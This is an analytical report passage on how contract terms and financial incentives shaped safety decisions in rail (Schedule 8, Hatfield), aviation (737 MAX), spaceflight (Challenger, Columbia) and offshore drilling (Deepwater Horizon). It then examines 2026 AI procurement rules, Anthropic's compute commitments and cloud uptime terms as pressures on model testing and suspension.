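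A score of 6.9 is not negligible, and people can respond to their employer's finances without thinking about their own bonus. Of the 32 respondents, 14 said that Schedule 4 had a negligible effect on performance across the network, and 14 said the same of Schedule 8. But 8 chose Schedule 8 as the greatest positive influence on performance, more than chose any other influence except Network Rail's punctuality and cancellation targets.

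The survey is weak evidence either way about the engineer with the cracked rail. It covered train performance, not safety, and only one respondent worked for an infrastructure manager, which would normally be the organisation that slows trains over damaged track. SYSTRA also warns that its samples were not representative.

One answer in the SYSTRA interviews does suggest that the payments can delay a precaution. Asked what would happen if a flood closed a line, some infrastructure managers and people from consumer and trade groups said that in a storm, Network Rail and the train companies might each wait for the other to impose speed restrictions, because whoever went first would bear the cost. One manager called this a "Mexican stand-off" and said it had happened on their network.

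If that is accurate, the contract changed a decision about safety, or at least its timing. But the published quotation gives no date or place, and it doesn't indicate whether trains were running too fast while the two sides waited. SYSTRA also cautions that its interviewees' statements are not necessarily correct. The account justifies examining the records of particular storms, but it is not enough evidence to show that the payments put anyone in danger.

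The stand-off fits a wider complaint about Schedule 8. ORR told SYSTRA that some people in the industry thought the incentives could reward companies for investing in ways to shift responsibility for delays instead of reducing them. Because the charge depends on who is blamed, each party can save money either by reducing delays or by having them attributed to someone else, which doesn't help passengers.

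### The Hatfield derailment

These interviews describe Network Rail under public ownership. Its predecessor, Railtrack, had shareholders, so delay payments reduced its profits. Steer pointed out in its study for ORR that many of the industry's financial incentives dated from that period and no longer worked as intended. The interviews may therefore understate the payments' effect on Railtrack.

On 17 October 2000, a high-speed train from London to Leeds derailed near Hatfield when a rail broke under it, killing four passengers. Railtrack knew that the rail was in poor condition and had planned to replace it, but had neither done so nor slowed the trains. Critics believed that Railtrack had been reluctant to delay trains because it had to pay for delays.

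The official investigation, which published its final report in 2006, traced the break to fatigue cracks in the rail. It criticised the maintenance contractor, Balfour Beatty, for how it managed inspection and maintenance, and Railtrack for how it managed the contractor and the replacement of the rail. These findings describe serious mismanagement of a known defect. A speed restriction might well have prevented the deaths, and delay payments created an incentive not to impose one, but the findings do not establish that anyone left the speed limit unchanged for that reason.

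Lord Cullen's rail inquiry, often mentioned alongside Hatfield, investigated an earlier accident, the 1999 collision at Ladbroke Grove in west London, which killed 31 people. The second part of his report, in 2001, covered safety management and regulation across the industry. It led to an independent accident investigation branch and the Rail Safety and Standards Board (RSSB), an industry body that sets standards and studies risk. Those reforms addressed who should investigate accidents and set standards, and are not evidence that delay payments caused either crash.

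After the Hatfield derailment, Railtrack feared similar cracks elsewhere and imposed more than a thousand speed restrictions, causing months of disruption. It had to compensate the operators, and the bill contributed to its financial collapse the following year. The payments did not stop its managers from slowing trains once they took the danger seriously. They may have underestimated the danger before the derailment, in which case better inspection might have changed their decision more than a lower charge for delay would have.

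### When slowing trains adds danger

A speed restriction can create safety risks by delaying trains, so keeping trains moving is not always the less safe choice. RSSB's *Improving the quantification of safety risk arising from delays and disruptions* found that falls on platforms, injuries between the platform and the train, signals passed at red and assaults on staff were all more likely on days when trains performed badly. When trains run late, passengers crowd onto platforms, which makes falls and injuries there more likely. Drivers may also meet more red signals, which gives them more chances to pass one by mistake.

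Its model estimates the harm related to delays at 32 "fatalities and weighted injuries" a year. This measure counts each injury as a fraction of a death, so the figure could represent a few deaths and many injuries. The research also considered trains stranded between stations and passengers who switch to other forms of transport. Anyone who switches to driving is more likely to die on the journey.

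The estimate may overstate the harm caused by delays. Ice makes trains late and platforms slippery, and a big football match can bring both delays and assaults. A comparison of days with few delays and days with many will count some of this harm as an effect of lateness unless it adjusts for such causes. The figure also covers delays of every kind, and speed restrictions account for only some of them.

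Still, the point is hard to dispute, and it affects real decisions. RSSB's *Safety data and performance* describes a tool, PRIMA, that compares the danger of a soil cutting collapsing onto the track with the danger and delay that a speed restriction would cause. RSSB has also used its model to work out what a train should do when its radio or other equipment fails, and slowing down at once is not always safest.

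Suppose a month-long restriction beside an unstable cutting would prevent 0.02 expected deaths from derailment and cause 0.005 through crowding and red signals. It would be worth imposing on safety grounds alone. Beside a more stable cutting, the same restriction might prevent only 0.002 expected deaths and still cause 0.005, so it would make the railway more dangerous.

Under Schedule 8, Network Rail pays the same amount for either restriction if they cause the same lateness, because the rate depends on lost fares. The payment therefore encourages managers to make the safer choice at the sounder cutting but discourages it at the unstable one. If an investigator finds that a manager refused a speed restriction, they can't conclude that the manager put money before safety without knowing what the manager believed about both risks.

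The same argument is open to abuse. A manager who wants to keep trains running can always cite crowded platforms, and a company that wants to release an AI system can point to the people it would help. A model like RSSB's makes such claims easier to check, because someone must estimate each risk and defend the estimate. For a new AI system, though, either estimate may be little better than a guess.

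### The regime in 2026

Britain's government is reorganising the railway around a new public body, Great British Railways, which would bring the track and many train services together. Much of the money paid for delays would then move between parts of the public sector. Department for Transport officials were already calling such payments a "money-go-round" when Steer interviewed them for its 2020 study.

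The Office of Rail and Road's rules for April 2024 to March 2029 include a way to switch off Schedule 8 payments for operators that join an integrated body of this kind. Switching them off would require new legislation, enough progress on the reorganisation, and other strong incentives for good performance. Other operators would keep Schedule 8, and delay attribution would continue across the network.

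In the meantime, ORR committed to resetting the punctuality targets and the Schedule 8 benchmarks and rates for the three years from April 2026. In *CP7 passenger train performance reset* (December 2025), Network Rail expects Great British Railways to start work before the three years end and to inherit the targets. It forecasts that punctuality will dip in 2026–27, mainly because of a busier timetable on the East Coast Main Line, and then recover.

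Network Rail also warned that unrealistic benchmarks would put more pressure on a fixed and already tight budget. This pressure could affect safety even if engineers never thought about delay payments. If the benchmark in the earlier example were half a minute too strict, Network Rail would lose an extra £28,000 every 28 days, or £364,000 a year, on that one group of services. Some of that money might otherwise have paid for track renewal. Network Rail had a motive to stress the danger because it was arguing for achievable targets, and it did not claim to have cut safety work to cover the payments. But it expected its assets to become less reliable by 2029 because of the amount of renewal it could afford.

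Switching off the payments would remove that cost for the operators it covered, but it would probably do less to relieve the pressure on managers to keep trains moving. If the people Steer and SYSTRA interviewed were right about their own motives, most of that pressure comes from targets, passengers and bad publicity, which would remain.

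## What accident investigations found about contract terms

The Hatfield investigation did not establish whether delay payments had influenced anyone's decision. Investigators of some other disasters had better evidence because they could obtain internal emails, minutes and contracts and question the people involved. Official reports on the Boeing 737 MAX, the Space Shuttle and the Deepwater Horizon oil rig describe organisations under pressure to save time or money. They are less clear about how much of that pressure came from contracts.

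### Boeing's promise to Southwest

Boeing had promised Southwest a simulator-training rebate of at least $1 million per aircraft. By January 2017, Southwest had ordered 200 Boeing 737 MAX aircraft and had an option on another 191, so the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure put the amount at stake at between $200 million and nearly $400 million. The committee's report, written by its Democratic majority staff, often uses accusatory language, but it quotes many of Boeing's own documents.

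The FAA grades pilot training for a new version of an aircraft from Level A, which only requires pilots to read printed material, up to Level E. For the MAX, Boeing wanted Level B, which allows a computer-based course without a simulator. The chief project engineer told committee staff that Level B was a "design objective" of the programme, so the goal affected the aircraft as well as the training.

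The MAX had larger engines than the 737NG, in a different position, which made it less stable in some conditions. To compensate, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on only one of the aircraft's two sensors that measured the wing's angle to the oncoming air. In both crashes, this sensor gave false readings and MCAS forced the nose down, more than 20 times on Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and four times on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019.

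Boeing recognised early that MCAS could jeopardise Level B training. In November 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly in a simulator, and called the result "catastrophic". Under FAA guidance, pilots should be able to respond within four seconds. Boeing repeated the finding in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018. The committee found no evidence that Boeing told the FAA, its customers or MAX pilots, and Boeing replied that it had no obligation to give the FAA those documents.

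The best evidence that the training goal affected MCAS comes from the minutes of a meeting in June 2013, which recorded both a decision and the reason for it more than five years before the first crash. Boeing employees planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system called Speed Trim, because emphasising it as a new function might lead to "a greater certification and training impact". A Boeing employee whose job included representing the FAA's interests agreed with the plan.

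In March 2016, managers approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power to move the aircraft's tail surface at low speeds. Within hours, Boeing asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' operations manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not know about the redesign. The committee could not tell whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request. In August 2016, the FAA provisionally approved Level B training, which it estimated pilots could finish in about two hours.

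### How much the rebate explains

The training goal clearly influenced how Boeing presented MCAS, but it is less clear how much the Southwest rebate contributed to that goal. Boeing was promising all its customers that their pilots would not need simulator training, and it said so in a press release in July 2014, two years before the FAA decided. In 2015, its chief technical pilot for the 737 warned colleagues that a simulator requirement would be "unrecoverable" for some customers because there were too few simulators. In 2017, he opposed simulator training when foreign airlines asked about it, and Boeing persuaded one of them to do without. The rebate depended on what the FAA required, so it does little to explain why Boeing would discourage a foreign airline from voluntarily training its pilots in a simulator.

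Boeing may have agreed to the rebate because it already intended to avoid simulator training, but the clause would still have made changing that plan more expensive. An internal estimate that counted the rebate among the costs of calling MCAS a new function would be much stronger evidence that the clause changed a decision.

It is also unclear whether simulator training would have saved lives. The day before the Lion Air crash, MCAS malfunctioned on the same aircraft. A third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit recognised the problem and told the crew how to cut power to the system, and they landed safely. This suggests better-informed pilots could have survived. But Boeing told airlines about MCAS in November 2018, four months before the Ethiopian crash, so information alone was not enough. A simulator course that left out MCAS would not have helped much either.

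The way Boeing described MCAS to the FAA may have mattered more than the training. If Boeing had classified it as safety-critical, the FAA would have examined it more closely and might have objected to its reliance on a single sensor. If so, the desire to avoid training could have contributed to the crashes by weakening the design review, even if no amount of training would have prevented them.

The Transportation Committee also documented pressure to keep to the schedule. Senior managers kept a clock in their conference room counting down to the MAX's first power-up and first flight. The programme's former head called the clock an "excitement generator" and told investigators that one of the team's mantras was "the value of a day". After the first flight in 2016, Boeing rewarded the chief project engineer with restricted stock options for keeping to the production schedule. In a 2016 survey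 of Boeing employees who represented the FAA, 39% of respondents perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

Some of this evidence is less directly connected to the crashes. In June 2018, Ed Pierson, a senior supervisor at the factory that built the MAX, emailed its general manager to say that schedule pressure was harming quality and safety. Pierson testified that when they met, he said the military would stop production in that situation, and that the manager replied that the military was not a profit-making organisation. Boeing kept increasing production, and the Lion Air crash followed three months later. Pierson's complaint is evidence that the factory was rushed, but the committee's account of the crashes focuses on the design of MCAS and faulty sensor readings, not on assembly mistakes.

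Several other failures contributed to the crashes. Boeing did not repeat its failure analysis of MCAS after redesigning it. A mechanic had fitted a refurbished sensor to the Lion Air aircraft the day before it crashed, and the captain of the flight that landed safely did not report that his crew had needed to cut the power. In December 2018, the FAA estimated that the MAX could have 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet without a fix, but it let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on one.

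Boeing and the FAA maintained that the MAX's certification had complied with the regulations. The committee took this as a sign that the regulations needed fixing. After the Lion Air crash, Boeing still defended its decision to leave MCAS out of the training manual and said MCAS did not affect flight safety. It later acknowledged that it had wrongly expected pilots to respond faster than they did, according to AirlineGeeks' *U.S. House Condemns Boeing, FAA in 737 MAX Disasters*. In response to the committee's report, Boeing said it had cooperated fully and had learned hard lessons from the accidents and its own mistakes. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, it admitted two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. A jury acquitted one of them, the former chief technical pilot, of fraud in 2022.

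### The penalty that did not stop Challenger

On 28 January 1986, the Space Shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of its two booster rockets that rubber O-rings were supposed to seal. NASA had bought the rocket motors from Morton Thiokol. It chose Thiokol mainly on cost, and the original contract was worth an estimated $800 million, according to the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident*.

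The original contract covered Thiokol's costs and added an award fee based on NASA's ratings of its work. From July 1983, NASA instead paid an incentive fee that depended strictly on costs. NASA could also penalise Thiokol for late deliveries, or for a Shuttle accident caused by a booster failure. The House Committee on Science and Technology's *Investigation of the Challenger Accident* (1986) estimated that Thiokol was eligible for an incentive fee of about $75 million at the time of the accident.

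The night before the Challenger launch, Thiokol's engineers warned that the O-rings might not seal properly in the cold, and the company advised NASA not to launch below 53°F (12°C). NASA officials challenged this advice, and Thiokol's managers withdrew it over their engineers' objections. The Rogers Commission concluded that they had done so to accommodate a major customer.

The written contract gave Thiokol little reason to hurry that night. Its boosters were already at the launch site, so postponing the launch would probably not have counted as a late delivery, and the penalty for an accident was a reason to wait. The possible loss of future business from NASA, to which the contract assigned no dollar amount, may have mattered more.

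A large penalty also has little effect on people who think an accident is extremely unlikely. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the presidential commission, found that NASA's managers put the risk of losing a Shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it closer to 1 in 100. If an accident would have cost Thiokol its entire $75 million fee, the expected loss from one launch was $750 by the managers' estimate and $750,000 by the engineers'. Doubling the penalty would have raised the managers' figure to only $1,500, while persuading them that the engineers were right would have raised it to $750,000.

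The Science Committee described the decision to launch Challenger as a logical conclusion from faulty premises. The sociologist Diane Vaughan later argued that NASA and Thiokol had gradually come to accept O-ring damage as normal because earlier flights had survived it. On her account, nobody knowingly traded the crew's safety for the schedule.

The incentive fee could have had more influence in the preceding years, when there was still time to redesign the joint. Suppose a redesign would have cost $50 million, and Thiokol lost 20 cents of its fee for every extra dollar it spent. Volunteering for the redesign would have cost Thiokol $10 million of its fee. If NASA had ordered the redesign and raised the agreed budget to match, Thiokol would have lost nothing. Under such a contract, a supplier has a good reason to wait for its customer to act.

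The House Committee on Science and Technology found that meeting flight schedules and cutting costs had taken priority over safety, but it did not show that the fee had delayed the redesign. NASA itself chose to keep flying during a planned 27-month effort to correct the joint. The pressure to fly more often came from NASA, which wanted to reach 24 flights a year, and not from Thiokol. The committee admitted that Congress and the White House had encouraged NASA in this.

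Another contract covered preparing Shuttles for launch. An award fee that took account of the contractor's safety record was worth at most 1% of the contract's value, while an incentive fee based on costs and the safe launch and recovery of the Shuttle was worth up to 14%. The larger fee rewarded safety only as an outcome. Most launches succeed even when tired workers skip a step, so such a payment does little to discourage skipping steps.

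Workers on this contract were tired. In the six months before the accident, some staff in critical jobs worked for weeks without a day off, often in shifts of 11 or 12 hours. Fatigue contributed to a dangerous incident on the mission just before Challenger's. The committee blamed the overtime partly on a shortage of spare parts, which forced workers to take parts from one Shuttle for another. It thought the balance of fees was wrong, but did not attribute the overtime to the fees.

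### Columbia and the deadline for Node 2

On 1 February 2003, the Shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth, killing all seven people on board. A piece of insulating foam had hit its left wing 82 seconds after launch, leaving a hole that let in superheated air during re-entry. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board examined the intense pressure to deliver Node 2, a section of the International Space Station, by a set date, and called the deadline an "artificial requirement".

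NASA had planned the Node 2 launch for 19 February 2004, and managers brushed aside suggestions that the date would be hard to meet. In a passage quoted by the World Socialist Web Site (2003), the board said that the White House and Congress had put NASA "on probation" and might halt construction of the station early if NASA could not meet its schedules and budgets. Missing the deadline could therefore have had serious consequences for NASA, but these were not delay penalties in a supplier's contract. The deadline resembled the FDA's review goals, which the agency had to meet to keep its fee programme.

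While Columbia was in orbit, managers decided not to seek images of the damaged wing. They had also let flights continue after foam broke off during a launch the previous October. A full investigation of the foam would have threatened the Node 2 launch date, which gave managers a reason to regard foam loss as a minor problem. But they had also seen many Shuttles return safely after foam strikes, so they might have regarded it as minor even without a deadline.

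The board also looked at NASA's contracts. Government Executive's *What Went Wrong* (2003) lists among its concerns that privatisation and performance incentives might have affected safety and the independence of component testing. Since 1996, United Space Alliance had done much of the day-to-day work on the Shuttles. Its contract let it keep 35% of any savings it made, but it had to pass safety gates before it could earn performance fees. Those gates did not bind the separate contractor that made the tank that shed the foam, or NASA's own managers, who led the discussions about the damaged wing.

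*NASA Responds to the Columbia Accident Report* (Cowing, 2003) quotes Harold Gehman, the accident board's chairman, as saying that every NASA manager denied there was any schedule pressure, while every worker at lower levels reported a lot of it. His remarks are a reason to be cautious about the railway interviews, in which it was often senior people who said that delay payments mattered little. However, NASA's workers were speaking after an accident, which may have made the pressure seem more important than it had at the time.

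### The daily cost of the Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010, oil and gas burst out of BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico and set fire to the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, killing 11 workers. BP had hired the rig from Transocean for about $500,000 a day. Including other contractors and equipment, drilling cost BP roughly $1 million a day. The well was nearly six weeks behind schedule and more than $58 million over budget.

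BP could save money by finishing early, but Transocean earned its daily rate for as long as the job lasted. If the contract were the main reason for haste, BP's staff should have hurried much more than Transocean's crew. Yet on the day of the accident, employees of both companies took an alarming pressure test result as a sign that the well was secure. The crew may have felt pressure from BP, their employer's customer, or they may simply have misunderstood the result.

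President Obama appointed a national commission to investigate the spill. Its report, published in January 2011, listed nine decisions that had increased the risk of a blowout and judged that most of them had probably saved time. For example, BP sent home a team of specialists without having them test the cement meant to seal the well. The commission concluded that, intentionally or not, many of the decisions had clearly saved the companies significant time and money.

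The commission criticised BP's team for having no formal system to check that a faster method was as safe as the slower one. It did not object to BP choosing faster methods as such. Its chief counsel had earlier told a hearing that he had found no case of someone consciously putting money ahead of safety.

At $1 million a day, a cement test lasting 10 hours would have cost BP about $420,000. The disaster eventually cost it more than $60 billion, so the test would have been worth running if it reduced the chance of a blowout by just 1 in 140,000. But BP's team believed that the cement job had gone well. As with Thiokol, the people in charge had failed to recognise the risk, so the enormous potential loss did not lead them to guard against it.

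The accident had other causes too. Halliburton supplied the cement, and its own laboratory tests had suggested that the mixture might be unstable. The blowout preventer, a device on the seabed meant to seal the well in an emergency, failed. The commission also blamed a weak regulator that lacked the expertise to supervise deepwater drilling.

### Why accident reports overstate or miss the role of contracts

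Accident investigators rarely examine similar projects that ended safely, so it is difficult to tell whether a contract raised the risk. Suppose 900 out of 1,000 large engineering projects have strict deadlines, and 10 of the 1,000 end in disaster. If deadlines make no difference, about 9 of those 10 disasters will involve one. If deadlines triple the risk, the expected number rises only to 9.6. Strict deadlines would appear in nearly all 10 accident reports in either case, so the reports alone could not show whether deadlines were dangerous.

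Some of the contract terms in these cases were common. Oil companies often hire rigs by the day, and most of their wells do not blow out. The Shuttle completed 17 missions between July 1983, when Thiokol's incentive fee began, and the Challenger accident. These contracts may have raised the risk, but they were not enough to cause a disaster on their own.

Hindsight makes the problem worse. Psychologists have found that people who know how an event turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was. The Transportation Committee received an estimated 600,000 pages of records about the 737 MAX. A collection that large would probably include someone complaining about a deadline, even at a company that had never had an accident. A countdown clock might look like harmless encouragement if the aircraft had flown safely.

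The Science Committee acknowledged that its Challenger report had "the advantage of hindsight". According to SpaceRef, a group that reviewed NASA's preparations to fly again after Columbia said the same of its own criticisms, although it had written them before the next launch. Records from before an accident, such as Boeing's 2013 minutes, are less affected by hindsight than later interviews, but an investigator who knows the outcome still decides which records to quote.

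Two investigations of the same accident can also disagree about what would have prevented it. The Rogers Commission thought it highly unlikely that NASA would have launched Challenger if the decision-makers had known all the facts. The House Committee on Science and Technology found no evidence that telling two senior managers about the engineers' concerns would have changed the outcome, and it blamed years of poor technical decisions more than poor communication. Since investigators with access to the same witnesses disagreed about the effect of a warning, investigators are unlikely to be able to isolate the effect of a contract fee.

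Accident reports can also understate the influence of contracts. Companies usually keep contract terms confidential, and investigators who concentrate on a failed part may never ask for them. The Transportation Committee's source for the Southwest rebate was a letter the airline sent in July 2019, after both crashes. A similar clause at a company with no accidents might never become public.

Investigators could partly correct for these problems by requesting a few comparable contracts that ended without an accident. For Boeing, they could examine an earlier version of the 737 that it sold without a training rebate. If Boeing resisted simulator training just as strongly for that aircraft, the rebate would look much less important. Any inquiry into the AI incidents of 2026 could also request comparable contracts.

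## What AI contracts require

Only a small part of the contracts that AI developers sign is public. The public documents include a purchasing order from the Pentagon, the papers that Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, filed before its stock market listing, and AI providers' standard customer terms. Their terms mostly put pressure on what happens after a release or on the company's overall finances. They seldom attach financial consequences to testing before release.

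### Thirty days from release

In a memorandum of 9 January, the Department of War (2026), as the US defence department now calls itself, told its AI office to arrange with suppliers for "the latest models to be deployed within 30 days of public release". This was to be a primary criterion for choosing suppliers. By contrast, Microsoft took 18 months to make GPT-4 available in its cloud for top secret government work, according to Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD’s AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026).

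The 30-day period starts when the developer releases the model to the public, on a date the developer chooses. The developer can therefore spend another month on its own safety evaluation without using any of that time. The deadline puts pressure on the work after release, much of which the department does itself.

Suppose the department needs 15 days to approve a model's security and 10 days to connect it to military systems. That leaves 5 days to test it on military tasks. If proper tests take 21 days, the department can deploy the model 16 days late, finish the tests after deployment, or cut them short. It could also ask for access before the public release and start early, which would be best for safety. The criterion might even lead a supplier to delay its public release until the military version was ready.

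Other parts of the memorandum make shorter testing more likely. It lists "test and evaluation and certification" among the "blockers" that officials must eliminate, and it sets up a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive any requirement not set by statute. Officials must report how fast they deploy, and future funding will depend mainly on how much the systems are used and how they affect missions. The memorandum proposes no measure of how thoroughly systems are tested, and Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts that people put less effort into unmeasured work when other work is rewarded. The memorandum also tells officials to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Imperfect alignment means that an AI system does not quite do what people intend.

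The case for the 30-day deadline is reasonable, but it is stronger for software that drafts reports than for software that helps choose targets, and the deadline applies to both. A year-old model may have weaknesses that its developer has since fixed, so slow approval can leave soldiers with the less safe version. Some faults also show up only in use, and the department plans to learn from field trials, with feedback within days.

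The memorandum is an instruction to officials, not a contract. It was one of three that the department issued that day to speed up its use of AI, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). It sets no financial penalty for going past 30 days, so a supplier that takes 45 days risks losing the next contract rather than a fixed sum. Contracting officers could write the criterion into contracts strictly or loosely. The memorandum clearly creates an incentive to hurry, but its text is not evidence that anyone has dropped a test as a result.

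### Any lawful use

AI developers usually forbid certain uses of their models in their terms, even when those uses are lawful. The January memorandum ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days, by 8 July 2026. Under such a clause, a supplier can't cite its own policy to refuse a lawful use.

This affects safety evaluation because tests cover only the uses that testers anticipate. A developer might test a model thoroughly for summarising documents and answering questions about supplies. If the department later uses it to help plan strikes, the earlier results are little help in predicting how it will behave. The clause widens the range of uses that need testing, and the 30-day criterion leaves less time to test them.

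Anthropic refused to accept the change. It had signed an agreement worth up to $200 million with the department in July 2025, and it would not let the department use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company a deadline to agree to any lawful use. When it refused, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and the department labelled it a supply chain risk, which restricts defence contractors from using its products in their military work.

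Anthropic sued in two courts. In March, a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the government's measures. In April, an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a designation the department had made under a separate law. As of April, the company could therefore keep working with other agencies, while the department still excluded it from defence contracts. Neither interim ruling settled who was right.

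The dispute was about how the department could use Claude, not how quickly Anthropic had to deliver it, so it is not an example of a deadline reducing testing. It does show that a contract's value can be a poor measure of the pressure on a supplier. Anthropic's revenue in 2025 was $4.6 billion, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report quoted by thezvi in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, so the whole agreement was worth about 4% of that. But the designation threatened Anthropic's business with every company that also sold to the military. Morton Thiokol was in a similar position the night before the Challenger launch, when its customer's goodwill probably mattered more than any fee in the contract.

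### Computing that Anthropic must pay for

Anthropic has committed to buying a large amount of computing power, much of it under take-or-pay terms. It had $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, according to the 10 November 2026 amendment to its share prospectus, as reported in Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Of this, $70.7 billion falls due in the year to 30 September 2027, or about $194 million a day.

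Other totals in the press are lower because they come from earlier documents or count different things. Reuters reported $518 billion in September from a confidential draft. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, left out the total, and journalists added up the individual deals to get $807 billion. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* warns that this sum mixes firm commitments with possible spending. According to National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1*, an amendment on 2 November gave a total of $895.4 billion, plus an estimated $150 billion to $175 billion under arrangements with no fixed amount.

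Anthropic could leave some of its largest deals more easily than others. *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* (CNA) carries Reuters' account of the September draft, and *7 figures to figure out Anthropic’s business*, by Muppidi and Hirsch, describes the later public filing.

| Supplier | Amount | Until | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | at least $111.1 billion | July 2033 | Anthropic pays any shortfall |
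| Amazon | at least $110 billion | April 2036 | Anthropic pays any shortfall |
| Microsoft | $31.4 billion | May 2033 | only if Microsoft commits a serious breach and fails to fix it |
| Broadcom (equipment leases) | about $161.2 billion | not stated | only if a party defaults |
| SpaceX, the owner of xAI | up to $84.5 billion | 2029 | 90 days' notice, starting in 2027 |

Mint's *Explained* adds that Anthropic can cancel the Amazon contract only if Amazon commits a material breach.

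None of these terms sets a date for releasing a model. The Amazon minimum averages $11 billion a year over ten years, and Anthropic can make up for a slow month at any time before 2036. A two-week delay for testing would have little effect on the ten-year total. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission wanted long measuring periods in power contracts for the same reason.

### How a fixed bill creates pressure to sell

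The pressure comes from having fixed costs but revenue that depends on use. Observer reports that usage-based sales made up 79% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and Muppidi and Hirsch note that many customers can cut their spending at any time.

A hypothetical developer sells $100 million of usage a week and needs $60 million of computing to supply it. If it rents computers only when it needs them, losing a week's sales costs it $40 million, because it saves the other $60 million. If it has reserved the computers, it loses the full $100 million, two and a half times as much, unless it finds another use for them.

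Postponing a new model costs a developer less than losing all sales, because customers can keep using the old one. Suppose the new model would raise sales by 10%. A week's delay would cost the developer $4 million if it rents computers as needed, or $10 million if it has reserved machines that sit idle. If customers are already using all its machines, the delay would cost little because the developer has no spare capacity to sell.

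Anthropic has been in that last position. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* quotes the filing's statement that customer demand "exceeds available compute". A shortage of computers should ease the pressure to launch, but it doesn't remove it, because a new model may fetch a higher price or need less computing per task. A model that needs 20% less computing per task lets the same machines do 25% more work.

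The shortage also makes testing more expensive. Anthropic uses a single pool of computers for customers, training and research, so a machine running a safety evaluation can't also serve a customer. In the first half of 2026, the company spent about $2.4 billion on serving customers and took in $16.3 billion, or about $6.80 for each dollar spent. Moving $1 million of computing from customers to safety tests could have cost it up to $6.8 million in sales. The true cost was probably much lower, because most of Anthropic's computing went to training, research and internal use, and the tests could have displaced some of that work instead.

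The balance could change when the machines Anthropic has ordered arrive. The company warned investors that its profit margins may shrink because new hardware will arrive before the revenue to pay for it. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest deals will cost an average of about $103 billion a year once suppliers have delivered the equipment. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about $17 billion, or $68 billion a year at that rate. If sales grow more slowly than capacity, Anthropic will have idle machines, and each week without a popular new model will cost it more than it does now. The pressure on its release decisions could then rise sharply even if it signs no new contracts.

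Unlike the start-up in the earlier example, which needed a payment by 31 December to survive, Anthropic can afford to wait for now. It had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, nearly twice what falls due in the year to September 2027. On 18 November it priced its shares at $83, which would bring it another $79 billion before fees (Anthropic, 2026). But about half of its $900.9 billion in commitments is due by the end of 2030, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. That comes to roughly $106 billion a year, so the company needs much higher sales or much more outside funding to meet them.

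*Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors in its IPO prospectus that new models drive customers' usage, and that a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases is inherent to staying at the frontier. The company also described safety work as resource-intensive, with an unclear financial return. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic also acknowledged new models could develop so quickly that it may not have enough time to evaluate and safeguard them.

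That sentence confirms only that Anthropic's lawyers consider a shortage of testing time possible. Companies list every risk they can think of in a prospectus, partly so that investors can't sue them later for hiding one. The sentence is not an admission that the company has skipped a test, and it does not connect the shortage to the computing contracts.

### What customers can claim when a model goes offline

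Customer contracts also affect the decision to switch off a model that is already in use. In the first half of 2026, 48% of Anthropic's revenue came through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to Mint. Many customers who buy this way deal with the cloud company and are covered by its uptime promises.

The terms that AWS and Anthropic had published by 2025 took very different approaches:

| | Amazon Bedrock | Claude, bought directly from Anthropic |
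|---|---|---|
| Uptime | credits below 99.9% a month | no promise in the standard terms |
| Credit | 10%, 25% or 100% of the month's charge | none in the standard terms |
| Cap on liability | 12 months' payments for the service | 12 months' fees |
| Right to suspend | includes use that poses a security risk | includes a risk to the service or a breach of its rules |

Large customers often negotiate their own terms, which may be stricter.

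A Bedrock customer might spend $1 million on a model in a 30-day month, spread evenly. If AWS suspends the model for seven days that month because of a safety problem, while the customer's software keeps sending requests and getting errors, AWS loses $233,000 in sales. Uptime for the month is 76.7%, below the 95% threshold, so the customer can also claim back its entire remaining bill of $767,000, which would bring AWS's total loss to $1 million.

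A two-day suspension would cost AWS just as much, because the credit rises in steps. The danger comes just before the last step, at 36 hours. An outage costs AWS about $286,000 in lost sales and credits after 35 hours and $1 million after 37, so a manager has a strong reason to bring the model back before anyone has finished checking the fix.

The cost also depends on the start date. If the seven days offline begin on the 27th, uptime falls below 95% in both months and the cost doubles to $2 million. Waiting until the 1st would save $1 million on this customer alone, but it would leave a suspect model running for four more days.

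All this assumes that AWS owes the credit. Its standard terms exclude outages that arise when it suspends a customer's right to use a service under the main customer agreement. That wording fits suspending one customer for misuse better than withdrawing a dangerous model from everyone, and a court might have to decide whether it covers both. If it does, the seven days cost AWS only the $233,000 in lost sales. A clearer contract would state that a suspension for safety reasons does not count as downtime, and would require the provider to explain those reasons afterwards so that it couldn't pass off an ordinary breakdown as a safety suspension.

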